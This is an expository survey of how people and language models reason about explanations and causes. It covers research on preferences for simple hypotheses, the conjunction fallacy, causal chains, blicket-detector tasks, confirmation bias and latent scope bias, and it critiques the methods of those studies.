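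Each world is a tree of categories, in which every member of a lower category also belongs to the ones above it. A program builds the tree and assigns members and properties to the categories. It then hides one or more facts, such as "all dalpists are rainy", and generates observations from which a reasoner could recover them. The program turns the logic into English, which GPT-4o paraphrases. The made-up category names prevent a model from relying on prior knowledge of real animals.

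Here is one of the simpler problems:

- **Known facts.** Rompuses and sarpers are both kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, and Jerry is a dalpist.
- **Observations.** Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all rainy.
- **Simplest hypothesis.** All dalpists are rainy.

A model could also answer that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy. This answer uses three hypotheses where one would be enough, but Sun and Saparov's "weak accuracy" counts it as correct because it explains every observation. Their "strong accuracy" requires an answer to match the simplest hypotheses exactly.

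They also give each answer a quality score. For an answer that explains all the observations,

quality = average number of times the answer's hypotheses are used / average number of times the simplest hypotheses are used.

An answer that leaves anything unexplained scores 0. In the example, "all dalpists are rainy" helps to explain three observations, so its average is 3. Each hypothesis in the longer answer explains one observation, so the average is 1 and the quality is 1/3. The score is therefore higher when each hypothesis helps to explain more observations. To compare the score with human judgment, Sun and Saparov had three people with graduate-level training choose the best of three hypotheses for 100 questions. The score matched the majority choice 79% of the time, while a rule based on length matched it 51% of the time.

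On the easiest problems, which had one hidden fact and a tree of height 1, all the models were more than 80% accurate by both the weak and the strong standard. Accuracy generally fell as the trees grew taller.

Problems with several hidden facts were much harder. From height 1 to height 2, the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5, but accuracy fell from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o. At height 4, a problem had on average 47 known facts, 20 observations and 6.6 hidden facts. All the models still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but they rarely gave the simplest explanation.

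The gap was smaller for stronger models, but it remained. Sun and Saparov gave chain-of-thought prompts to GPT-5.4 and o3, two OpenAI models trained to reason. On the shorter trees, the models' weak accuracy was often nearly perfect, but their strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the trees grew.

Most of the evidence suggests that models failed to find the simplest hypothesis because of limited ability rather than a preference for complex ones. A model biased against simple hypotheses should avoid them on easy problems too, but the models usually found them there. Some of the common errors were plain mistakes, such as concluding that all mammals are cats when the hidden fact was that all cats are mammals, or mentioning things that were not in the problem. Eight worked examples of the same difficulty also improved strong accuracy and quality on the taller trees, whereas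 eight easy examples made no significant difference.

Other errors are more ambiguous. Models sometimes added an unnecessary hypothesis or repeated an observation as its own explanation. The prompts that Sun and Saparov print ask for hypotheses that explain all the observations, but they don't ask for as few as possible, so a model may have been able to find a simpler answer if asked. One test would be to show the model both answers and ask which is the better explanation. If it chose the simpler one, it had probably failed to find that answer originally, rather than failed to recognize it as better.

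Sun and Saparov's test could not have detected the human bias. Lombrozo's students chose the simple explanation when it was probably wrong, but in Sun and Saparov's worlds the simplest answer is always right, so a model that favored simple explanations too strongly would still score well. Sun and Saparov conclude that models fall short of "human-level parsimony", but they did not have people solve the problems, so the comparison has no human baseline.

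### When a detail makes a story seem more likely

For any two statements A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A is true).

P(A and B) equals P(A) times P(B given A). Since P(B given A) cannot be more than 1, P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). Someone who judges the combination more probable than A alone commits the conjunction fallacy.

The best-known example comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second because it sounds more like her. But if there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller, and an 80% chance that she is active in the feminist movement if she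 is a bank teller, the chance that she is both is only 4%.

Another of their examples involves explanation more directly. People judged it more probable that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off diplomatic relations with it than that the United States would break off relations at all. Adding the invasion makes the story less probable but gives the break a cause. Lombrozo cites this as evidence that people use the quality of an explanation to judge its probability. Linda's feminism fits her description, which is a looser kind of coherence, but it does not explain why she would work in a bank. Results on problems like Linda's are therefore only indirect evidence about how a respondent judges causal stories.

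Recent models commit the conjunction fallacy less often than people. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) compared GPT-5 with a large set of human judgments in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people, according to figures quoted in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports even lower rates on 50 items. Gemini Flash 3, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never broke the rule, while Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%.

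These models were inconsistent in other probability judgments. *OptimismBench* also tested whether their judgments moved steadily in one direction as a dose increased, and all five reversed direction on 28% to 33% of those items. They may have done well on conjunctions partly because the conjunction rule is well known.

Random variation in a model's answers can produce some violations without any bias. Suppose a model's estimates average 20% for A and 18% for the combination of A and B, but vary by several points from one answer to the next. If a researcher asks about each in a separate conversation, the combination will sometimes get the higher estimate by chance. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* describes two ways to deal with this. One is to average the difference P(A and B) − P(A) over many items, so that random errors tend to cancel out.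 The other is to ask for all the estimates in one answer as well as separately. But putting the two statements side by side also makes the rule easier to notice.

Familiarity is a more serious problem. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on an original conjunction problem and an edited version. Both asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original correctly in all 500 responses and the edited version incorrectly in all 500, regardless of the order of the options. It was confident both times, giving the correct answer an average probability of about 90% in the original and less than 3% in the edited version.

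The 500 responses are all to the same problem, so they don't show how often Jev would fail on others, but they do rule out random error. On the edited item, Jev erred in the same direction as people, and more consistently than any human group in these studies.

Knowing the famous answer to the Linda problem can also cause mistakes. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changes Linda's description to state outright that she is active in the feminist movement. The question is then whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. The description now gives the answer, but a respondent who remembers only that "bank teller" is correct in the original problem will get it wrong. The paper's examples of answers corrupted by the original puzzle include one from o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model.

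Disguising a problem lowers models' performance on other probability puzzles too. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models on two sets of probability exercises. Average accuracy was 96% on standard exercises but 59% on counterintuitive ones, and it fell by more than 20% when disguised versions replaced the familiar wording. A misleading suggestion in the prompt lowered performance by up to 34%. The exercises cover many kinds of puzzle, so these figures are not estimates for the conjunction fallacy, but they suggest that Jev's failure was not a fluke.

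Current models probably commit the conjunction fallacy less often than people do, but the size of the difference depends on how closely the test items resemble those in their training data. The most useful next test for explanatory bias would use new causal stories modelled on the Polish example. Half of the added events would explain the outcome, and half would be equally probable but unrelated to it. If a model overrated the probability of a combination only when the added event explained the outcome, the story's coherence would be the likely reason.

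### The middle of a chain

A cause can also seem stronger because of its place in a story. Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues, in *Chain Versus Common Cause* (2024), asked people and models to judge the same causal link in different settings. One example was the claim that more loan defaults lead to more inflation:

- **Chain.** High interest rates lead to loan defaults, which lead to inflation.
- **Common cause.** Loan defaults lead to high interest rates and, separately, to inflation.
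- **Control.** Loan defaults lead to inflation, with no mention of interest rates.

The link from defaults to inflation is the same in each case. Once defaults are known to have occurred, their causes and other effects should not change the chance that they produce inflation. Keshmirian and colleagues define the bias as a departure from this norm.

Keshmirian and colleagues planned for 300 participants and had 323 after exclusions. On a 100-point scale, people rated the link about 9 points higher in the chain than under the common cause, and about 7 points higher than in the control. Ratings for the common cause and the control did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that people see the middle of a chain as a mechanism, which makes the link seem more reliable. They also suggest that the middle cause may seem stronger because another cause supports it.

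The human result is uncertain. Both differences were statistically significant, but their Bayes factors, 0.71 and 0.86, slightly favour no difference. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit none, and a value below 1 favours none. The scenarios also gave no figures for the strength of the link. A participant might reasonably assume that someone who describes a whole chain knows more about how it works, which would weaken the case that the higher rating is an error.

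Keshmirian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous Supreme Control at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At temperature T, the program raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. As T approaches 0, it almost always picks the most probable word. At 1, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and above 1 it picks unlikely words more often. The researchers tried temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 (halved for Luminous) and collected 100 answers for each combination of model, question and temperature.

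Averaged over all the temperatures, the models also rated the link highest in the chain. The rest of the pattern was different.

| Difference in average rating | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Chain minus common cause | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| Chain minus control | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Common cause minus control | Not significant | 9.8 |

People responded differently to the chain than to the other two settings, whereas the models' responses differed most between the control and the two settings that mentioned a third event. The models may have been responding mainly to the additional causal information, whether or not it formed a chain. If so, the mechanism account that Keshmirian and colleagues offer for people explains only a small part of the models' responses.

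Comparing the results by temperature further weakens the likeness between the models and humans. At temperature zero, GPT-4 made no distinction between the chain and the common cause, and the other two models made little distinction at low temperatures. The models came closest to the human results at temperatures between 1.0 and 1.9. Above that, their answers became too random.

Finding no difference at temperature 0 does not prove that a model has no bias. Suppose a model answers "70" with a probability of 80% and "80" with a probability of 20% for the chain, and with probabilities of 90% and 10% for the common cause. At temperature 0, it will answer "70" every time in both cases. At temperature 1, its answers will average 72 for the chain and 71 for the common cause. Testing at temperature 0 misses this small difference in the model's probabilities because it shows only the most probable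 answer.

The same defence does not work for temperatures above 1, where the added randomness distorts the model's own probabilities. Keshmirian and colleagues measured likeness by the Wasserstein distance between the chain and common-cause answers, which is the average distance that answers in one set would have to move to match the other. It is never negative, and chance alone makes it larger when answers are widely scattered. Two sets of 100 answers drawn at random from the whole scale would typically be about 4 points apart, even with no bias. Some of the increase at high temperatures may therefore be noise.

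Trying many temperatures and reporting the range that best fits people also gives the models many chances to match. Keshmirian and colleagues acknowledge that variation among people differs from variation among one model's answers, but they still take the results as evidence that language use supports the bias. A fairer comparison would fix the temperature at 1 in advance and test whether the chain was rated higher than the other two settings, and whether those two were rated the same.

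## Assuming that one cause is enough

In Lombrozo's problems, Tritchet's syndrome was enough to cause both symptoms, but many causes produce their effects only in combination with others. A spark starts a fire only where there is something to burn, and a seed needs water as well as warmth to sprout. Someone who assumes that one cause is enough will misunderstand such cases. This habit is related to the preference for simple explanations, but it concerns how causes combine rather than how many there are.

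Psychologists study this assumption with a blicket detector, a machine that lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the task in 2000 to study how young children learn about causes. Blickets look like the other objects, so the only way to find them is to put objects on the machine and see whether it lights up.

The machine follows either a disjunctive rule, where any one blicket is enough to turn on the light, or a conjunctive rule, where all the blickets must be on the machine together. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example of each. Either an intruder or the wind may set off a burglar alarm, whereas a heart attack might require both high cholesterol and a genetic susceptibility.

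### Two rounds with one machine

Suppose a learner watches someone try three objects on a machine, and then three new objects on the same machine.

| Round | Objects on the machine | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cube, ball or cone alone | Off each time |
| 1 | Cube and ball | Off |
| 1 | Ball and cone | Off |
| 1 | Cube and cone | On |
| 2 | Ring alone | Off |
| 2 | Star alone | Off |
| 2 | Ring and bell | On |
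| 2 | Ring, star and bell | On |

Nobody tries the bell alone, so the second round has two possible explanations. Either the bell is the only blicket, or the ring and the bell are both blickets and the machine needs both. The first round favours the second explanation, because no object lit the machine alone but the cube and cone did so together. The best answer is therefore the ring and the bell. A learner who expects a disjunctive rule will name only the bell because the ring did nothing by itself, even though the cube also did nothing by itself and still lit the machine when combined with the cone.

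Christopher Lucas and colleagues used this design in 2014. After seeing evidence for a conjunctive rule, young children readily applied it to the new objects, while adults often went back to a disjunctive one. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the children as equally good with both rules when they had enough evidence. A later study found the same difficulty in adults from different cultures and economic backgrounds. One suggested reason is that children have weaker expectations about how causes work, which makes them more open to an unusual rule.

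### Separating bad tests from bad conclusions

The first language models tested on the task could not use the evidence well enough under either rule to show a measurable bias towards one of them. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) described the machines in words and asked models which objects were blickets and which known machine a new one resembled. The models, which included GPT-3, could not work out the causes from the observations. Google's LaMDA also did badly in *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), scoring between 0.44 and 1.12 on the task Lucas designed, compared with 3.42 on a simple question about gears.

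GX-Chen and colleagues used better models and turned the task into a text game. The prompt places the model in a room with a machine and some objects. The model types commands such as "put object 0 on machine", and after each one the game shows whether the light is on. It has up to 32 steps and can stop early. It then gets the full record and answers whether each object is a blicket. It succeeds only if every answer is right. Each game had four or eight objects, two of which were blickets.

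The main experiments covered GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek's chat model and its reasoning model R1, the Qwen team's reasoning model QwQ, and Google's Gemma 3. GX-Chen and colleagues tried several prompts, including chain-of-thought, and three descriptions of the task. In one description, blickets have "blicketness" inside them, a phrase that makes a conjunctive reading more natural.

They compared the models with a program that looks for the most informative move. With N objects, each of which may or may not be a blicket, and two possible rules, there are 2^(N+1) hypotheses, or 512 for eight objects. If all the hypotheses that still fit the record are equally likely, then

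information gain in bits = log₂ (hypotheses before the test / hypotheses after it).

A test that cuts 512 hypotheses to 128 gains 2 bits of information. Before each move, the program calculates the expected gain from adding or removing each object and makes the change with the largest expected gain.

The program found every blicket under both rules. The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under conjunctive rules than disjunctive ones. The performance gap between the two kinds of rule appeared across models and prompts, and remained when GX-Chen and colleagues used the best prompt for each model.

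A model can fail because it runs uninformative tests or because it misreads informative ones. GX-Chen and colleagues measured how informative the tests were by counting the hypotheses that remained after each step. GPT-4o eliminated hypotheses faster than the other models, while Gemma 3 and R1 sometimes did worse than an agent that moved objects at random. The models were less efficient under conjunctive rules, whereas the program, with eight objects, needed fewer steps on average for a conjunctive rule (12.7) than for a disjunctive one (14.6). Across combinations of model, prompt and rule, the information gained had a rank correlation of 0.76 with success. Longer answers were associated with slightly lower accuracy.

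To measure the models' conclusions separately from their tests, the researchers gave the models ready-made records and asked only the final questions. On conjunctive machines, every model did better with the program's record than with one GPT-4o had produced, so poor tests were part of the problem. But even with the program's record, only R1 came close to perfect, and GPT-4o still did worse under the conjunctive rule than under the disjunctive one. This is the study's strongest evidence that the models made an error, because the program's record rules out all but one hypothesis, so no expectation about how causes usually work can justify a wrong answer.

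One GPT-4o transcript shows how the error can happen. Objects 2 and 5 were both blickets, but GPT-4o wrote, falsely, that object 2 had turned on the light by itself, and concluded that object 5 was not a blicket. A strong expectation of a disjunctive rule would produce this kind of mistake, though one transcript can't show how common it is.

### Adults, children and the remedy

GX-Chen and colleagues also gave eight models a text version of the two-round task. They measured how often each model called the doubtful object (the ring, in the example above) a blicket, and compared the results with human data that Gopnik and colleagues published in 2017. Like adults, the models generally favoured the disjunctive answer even after evidence for a conjunctive rule, whereas four-year-olds followed the evidence.

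The models also explored differently from children. When the machine was disjunctive, the models tried fewer combinations and stopped sooner, whereas children explored about as much under either rule. GX-Chen and colleagues had no data on how adults explore, so they could not tell whether the models explored like adults.

Their remedy makes the model consider more hypotheses before it acts:

1. The model writes a set of hypotheses as short computer functions, each of which predicts the light from the objects on the machine. The procedure discards duplicates and gives the rest equal weight.
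2. A program runs each function on the record so far and eliminates any that gets an observation wrong.
3. The model sees the surviving hypotheses and chooses a move that should disprove some of them.
4. The cycle repeats, and the model writes new hypotheses if none survive. At the end it answers the questions with both the surviving and the eliminated hypotheses in view.

The researchers started with 16 to 96 hypotheses in the eight-object game. With more hypotheses, the model explored and answered better, and the gap between the two rules disappeared.

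The reason the remedy works is less clear. The original instructions mention only "some hidden rule", but the prompt that asks for hypotheses limits them to machines that need either one blicket or all of them. This reveals that conjunctive rules are possible, which may account for part of the gain. The program also checks the hypotheses against the record, so the model no longer has to. A fairer comparison would name the two rules in the ordinary game as well.

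### Who benefits from choosing the tests

Most experiments that found the adult difficulty had people watch a fixed series of trials. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let one group of adults test whatever combinations of objects they liked. Each person in a second group watched the tests of someone in the first. The study renamed blickets "nexioms" and used four objects, two of which were causes. It recruited 306 adults, with 51 per rule in each group.

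Six models played the same game and chose their own tests, with 24 trials per rule. The table shows the share of attempts that identified both the rule and the exact objects.

| Respondent | Conjunctive | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
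| DeepSeek chat | 4% | 46% |

Every model did worse under the conjunctive rule, as people did, but the gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GPT-5 to 67 for the DeepSeek reasoning model. GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that the best models did worse than "top" humans on conjunctive rules, but they selected those people for their perfect answers.

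DeepSeek's result seems odd because its reasoning model was the one that read the program's records almost perfectly for GX-Chen and colleagues. The results may differ because the model had to gather the evidence itself in this study, though DeepSeek may also have changed the model between the two studies.

These scores overstate the preference for disjunctive rules, at least in people. Under the conjunctive rule, 16% of the adults who ran their own tests got both the rule and the objects wrong, but another 16% chose the right rule and named the wrong objects. The second group had not assumed that one cause was enough. A study of the bias should therefore report answers about the rule separately from answers about the objects.

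People did much better when they ran their own tests. On conjunctive machines, 69% of those who did so named the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. A third group of 102 people proposed tests but saw the outcomes of somebody else's, and only 12% of those with conjunctive machines named the right objects. Planning tests evidently did not help people who could not see the results. This group did worse than the watchers, perhaps because the outcomes they saw were not relevant to the questions they had in mind.

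Samiei and colleagues also say that models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests, but their experiment cannot establish this because every model chose its own. The nearest evidence is from GX-Chen and colleagues, whose models did better on conjunctive machines when they watched tests chosen by a program. They did better because the program chose much better tests than GPT-4o did.

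Adults ran 9.6 tests on average under the conjunctive rule and 6.4 under the disjunctive one. Samiei and colleagues conclude that conjunctive rules require more evidence. An object that lights the machine alone is certainly a cause, but when two objects light it together, either one might have been enough.

But whether conjunctive rules take longer to learn depends on where the learner starts. If two of four objects are blickets, a learner can identify them on a disjunctive machine in four tests by trying each object alone and seeing which two turn on the light. On a conjunctive machine, all four of those tests would leave the light off. The learner could instead put on every object except one, leaving out a different object each time. The light would stay off whenever a blicket was missing, so four tests would again identify both. This is consistent with GX-Chen's program needing a similar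 number of steps for the two rules. Conjunctive rules take longer for a learner who starts with single objects, as the average adult did, and starting that way makes most sense for someone who expects one object to be enough.

### When the rule itself changes

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) found no disjunctive bias in the ordinary task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the rule and the blickets correctly every time under both rules. The instructions named the two possible rules, which GX-Chen's ordinary instructions did not. The model was also newer than those GX-Chen tested. Either difference could explain the perfect score.

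They then made the task harder by changing the rule without warning. The machine might at first require objects A and B together, then respond only to C after a set number of successes. The model has to detect that a rule it has confirmed several times no longer holds, and search for the new one.

Alderete and colleagues tested whether scaffolding, meaning software that organises a model's work from outside, would help. One component divides the task into four stages: trying single objects, trying combinations, evaluating the evidence and verifying the answer. The other uses a smaller model to check for signs that the current hypotheses are inadequate. When it finds strong enough signs that a previously reliable rule has stopped working, it sends the main model a message that the rule appears to have changed and adds a stage for investigating the change.

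When the new rule was disjunctive, scaffolding made little difference. The model was right in 87% of 110 episodes without scaffolding, 77% with the stages alone, and 89% with both components. Most of the failures happened because the model's last successful test had triggered the change and it answered before seeing any evidence of the new rule. When it saw such evidence, it was right at least 97% of the time in all three versions.

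The versions performed differently on a harder new rule, which required three objects together. In episodes where the model saw evidence of the change, it was 80% accurate without scaffolding and 100% accurate with both components. In a larger experiment with the same rule, the four stages accounted for 94% of the improvement in accuracy, while the monitor mainly kept the model from answering too soon. The drop without scaffolding could reflect a remaining preference for single causes, but finding three objects among five is also harder than finding one.

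Alderete and colleagues describe the monitor as expanding the model's hypothesis space, the set of explanations it can consider, but they wrote the possible expansions in advance. One of these was that the rule had changed, so the model did not have to think of that possibility itself. Scaffolding gave no reliable benefit when the order of the objects mattered or when the right objects worked only 70% of the time, even though the monitor included prewritten expansions for both cases.

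### Testing a guess by trying to break it

A learner who has settled on the wrong rule may keep it by running only tests that seem likely to confirm it. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this confirmation bias in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was "increasing numbers". Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" can propose triples like 8, 10, 12 and hear "yes" every time. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would reveal the mistake, because it also gets a "yes" but doesn't fit the guess.

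Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave models similar problems with varied rules and up to 45 rounds of guessing and testing. They measured

ratio = tests the current guess forbids / tests it allows,

so a lower ratio means more confirmation bias. Wason's participants had a ratio of 1.79 if their first announced rule was correct and 0.24 if it was not. The eleven model set-ups, which counted some models twice, with and without written reasoning, had ratios between 0.14 and 0.72. Set-ups with higher ratios tended to solve more problems.

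Jhaveri and colleagues tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. In one, they prompted the model to construct a triple opposite in some respect to its last one. In the other, they prompted it to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Across the six set-ups with written reasoning, the prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. In the other five, the first prompt raised it only from 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%.

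The "opposites" prompt did carry over to the blicket task. Jhaveri and colleagues adapted it for machines with four or eight objects and three possible rules, one of them an exclusive "or". The success rate rose in all five set-ups with written reasoning, by between 2 and 29 percentage points, with the largest gain in Qwen3-32B. Without written reasoning, two set-ups improved and two got worse.

They also fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on tests that the models had proposed in the number task under the "opposites" prompt. The fine-tuned models then did better than the originals on the blicket task, without the prompt or any training on blickets. The gain was smaller than from using the prompt directly on the blicket task.

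None of this shows that the remedy reduces a preference for disjunctive rules. The success rates combine all the rules, and the ratio is a poor guide to this mistake. Suppose the learner in the two-round example guesses that the bell alone is enough, when the machine needs both the ring and the bell. Under both the guess and the true rule, the machine can't light without the bell, so tests without the bell can't expose the error. Testing the bell alone would expose it, and the guess allows that test. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha made the general point in 1987 that a test a guess allows can refute it if the true rule is narrower than the guess. A conjunctive rule is narrower than the disjunctive rule with the same blickets, so a learner who wrongly assumes that one cause is enough needs more tests that the guess allows, provided that each involves only one suspected cause.

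### Bias or sound expectation

Expecting a disjunctive rule could be reasonable. If most everyday effects have causes that are enough by themselves, a learner with little evidence should expect the same of the next effect. Samiei and colleagues see the adult preference as an efficient default that people may give up when they can run their own tests.

It is hard to say how common single sufficient causes are. Flipping a switch seems to be enough to turn on a light, but the light also needs a working bulb and a power supply. People usually treat those as background conditions, but someone who counted them as causes would find conjunctive rules everywhere.

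Strong evidence should override even a sound expectation. If the machine is reliable, the first round of the example is impossible under a disjunctive rule. A defender of the rule could suppose that the machine sometimes fails, say by staying dark one time in ten when it should light up. The cone, for example, could then be a sufficient cause only if the machine had failed twice, once with the cone alone and once with the ball and cone. The probability of both failures is 1 in 100. A learner who first thought disjunctive rules nine times as likely as conjunctive ones should now favour a conjunctive rule by roughly ten to one. Adults and models that still leave out the ring in the second round are therefore giving their expectation too much weight, unless they are treating the new objects as following a different rule.

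Some wrong answers may also come from misunderstanding the word "blicket" rather than the machine. A respondent might take it to mean an object that lights the machine by itself, and so deny that the ring is one despite understanding the machine perfectly. Asking what would happen with the bell alone avoids the word.

Researchers could distinguish a bias from a sound expectation by telling respondents how common the two rules are. Suppose a factory makes machines that come with three objects. In some machines, one object, chosen at random, turns on the light by itself. In the others, two objects, chosen at random, must be on together. The respondent sees only the second round of trials and estimates the probability that the bell alone would leave the machine dark. Those trials fit one of the three single objects and one of the three pairs, so they favour neither kind of machine. The right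 answer is therefore the share of machines that need two objects.

A respondent told that this share is 20% or 80% should answer with the same figure. A bias as strong as the one in Lombrozo's disease problems, where the complex explanation had to be four times as likely as the simple one to be favoured equally, would lower those answers to about 6% and 50%. If a model answered correctly in both cases and favoured the bell alone only when it had no figures, its preference would be an expectation about the world that better information overrides.

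## Overlooking causes that were not mentioned

The blicket detector is a closed world, because every possible cause is an object that the learner can pick up and test. Elsewhere the real cause may be something nobody has mentioned, and a reasoner can go wrong by treating the stated possibilities as the only ones. At least three different mistakes fit that description:

- **Ignoring alternative causes.** A kitchen smells of smoke. The cook knows that the toast burned and is certain that this explains the smell, without considering that the neighbours may have lit a bonfire.
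- **Ignoring a common cause.** More people drown when ice cream sales are high. Someone who concludes that ice cream causes drowning has overlooked hot weather, which increases both.
- **Penalising an explanation for effects nobody has checked.** Burnt toast would cause the smell. A faulty toaster would cause the smell and also trip a fuse. Nobody has looked at the fuse box, but the cook prefers the burnt toast because it predicts nothing that remains unchecked.

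Psychologists call the cook's preference for the burnt toast explanation a latent scope bias. An explanation's latent scope is the number of effects it predicts that nobody has yet observed or ruled out. This bias concerns missing effects, whereas the other two mistakes concern missing causes. All three differ from claiming that something causes an outcome that is just as common without it, because that error is about data the reasoner already has.

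### Effects nobody has checked

*Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope* (Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer, 2010) introduced the latent scope bias with problems about magic spells. In one problem, the spell Delimenta causes lumps and spots, and the spell Homorula causes lumps, spots and bumps. Nothing else is known to cause these symptoms. Daryl has lumps, but nobody knows whether he also has spots or bumps.

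If the two spells are equally common and always produce all their effects, each has a 50% chance of being the cause. Thirty people typed the explanation they found most satisfying for problems like this one. They named the spell with fewer unchecked effects 72% of the time and the other spell 7% of the time. The remaining answers favoured neither.

Khemlani and colleagues then tested several explanations that would make this preference reasonable. People might have taken "we don't know" to mean that Daryl had no bumps. But when another group rated how likely such a symptom was, their ratings averaged 0.03 on a scale from −3 to +3, almost exactly the midpoint. People might also have assumed that the narrower spell was more common. But 80% of answers still favoured the narrower spell when the problems stated that both spells were equally common and always had their effects.

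In a further experiment, Khemlani and colleagues replaced the spells with diseases and told participants that some blood test results had not come back. On the same seven-point scale, participants rated the likelihood of the narrower disease at 0.85 on average and the broader one at 0.40. Making one disease up to twice as common as the other had no reliable effect on the ratings. The experiment had only 25 participants, and the researchers make no strong claim about how people use such frequencies.

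They also found the preference with odd everyday events, for which people chose the narrower explanation 64% of the time. In one example, George dyed his hair black and then shaved his head. Participants could say either that he had found lice, which would explain little else, or that he was having a mid-life crisis, which could explain a great deal. This is weaker evidence, because lice may be more likely than a mid-life crisis to make someone shave his head.

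Samuel Johnson and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because people guess whether the unchecked effect is present from how common it is in general. Suppose that two diseases each affect 1% of patients and nobody has both. The first causes only a rash, the second causes a rash and a fever, and nothing else causes either symptom. Only 1% of all patients have a fever, so a doctor may guess that a patient with a rash has no fever and conclude that the patient has the first disease. But half the patients with a rash have the second disease, and therefore a fever.

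### How strong is the latent scope bias?

In *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, Stephan (2023) argued from six experiments with 2,200 participants that few people make this error. In one scenario, half the members of a tribe are hunters, who carry spears, and half are spear fishermen, who carry spears and nets. You meet a tribesman with a spear and don't know whether he has a net.

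When participants had to choose, 80% said that he was more likely to be a hunter. Another group answered on a scale whose midpoint meant that both were equally likely, and 74% of them chose the midpoint, while 24% favoured the hunter.

Some of those who favoured the hunter had a good reason. Anyone close enough to see a spear should also be able to see a net, so a net that nobody has noticed probably isn't there. Stephan therefore replaced the spear with a feathered headdress and the net with a golden molar, which is easy to miss. All 50 participants who used the scale then rated the two possibilities equally likely. But 93% of those who had to choose still picked the hunter, and some explained that one is more likely to meet a hunter on land. Having to choose seems to have made them look for a reason to prefer one possibility.

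The word "satisfying" in the spell problems causes a different difficulty. A spell with fewer symptoms is better news for its victim, so a participant could find it more satisfying without thinking it more likely.

In his last experiment, Stephan tried to remove all these influences. Participants saw a partly submerged duck with one blue feature visible, either its beak or its feet, and judged whether the mutation responsible affected only that feature or both. About 6% favoured the narrower mutation. This rose to 12% when they had learned that only 5% of ducks had the hidden feature, which suggests that a minority do reason as Johnson's account predicts.

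In 2024, Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues replied in *The latent scope bias* with a review of 44 studies, including Stephan's. Most of the studies found a preference for the narrower explanation. The researchers also asked 187 people to type their own explanations of a patient's symptoms. When the question asked for the most satisfying explanation, 55% of answers named the narrower disease. When it asked for the most likely one, 62% did, so the word "satisfying" did not cause the preference. About a third of the answers committed to neither disease.

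The review makes a strong case that the bias is real but does not show that it is large. Asking for "the most likely explanation" implies that there is one, when in fact the explanations are equally likely. The new problems also did not explain why some symptoms were unconfirmed, so participants could have inferred that they were absent. The bias is therefore probably small when people can easily answer "equally likely" and much larger when the question prompts them to choose one cause. The reply points out that real decisions often force a choice too, and then even a slight preference can have large effects.

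All these experiments tested people. A test for language models should offer "equally likely" as an answer, because a model that had to name one cause would be wrong either way. The test should also explain why the effect is unchecked. A second version could make the broader explanation twice as common, which would raise its probability to 67%. A model that still chose the narrower explanation would have the bias, since the two explanations would no longer be equally likely.

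### Two causes and a leak

Researchers measure how much a reasoner allows for unmentioned causes by using a collider, a causal structure in which two independent causes share one effect (C1 → E ← C2). In the smoky kitchen example, C1 could be burnt toast, C2 the neighbours' bonfire, and E the smell of smoke.

A formula called the leaky noisy-OR gives the probability of the effect:

P(E=1 | C1, C2) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m1)^C1 (1 − m2)^C2

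C1 and C2 are 1 when the cause is present and 0 when it is absent. The causal strengths m1 and m2 are the probabilities that each cause, when present, produces the effect by itself. The leak, b, is the probability that the effect occurs when neither cause is present, perhaps because a candle has gone out or wiring has overheated. The formula multiplies the probabilities that each source fails to produce the smell, then subtracts the result from 1. An absent cause has an exponent of 0, so its term is 1 and doesn't change the product. The rule is disjunctive because either cause can produce the effect alone, just as one blicket is enough to activate the blicket detector, but here a cause can be present and fail to produce the effect.

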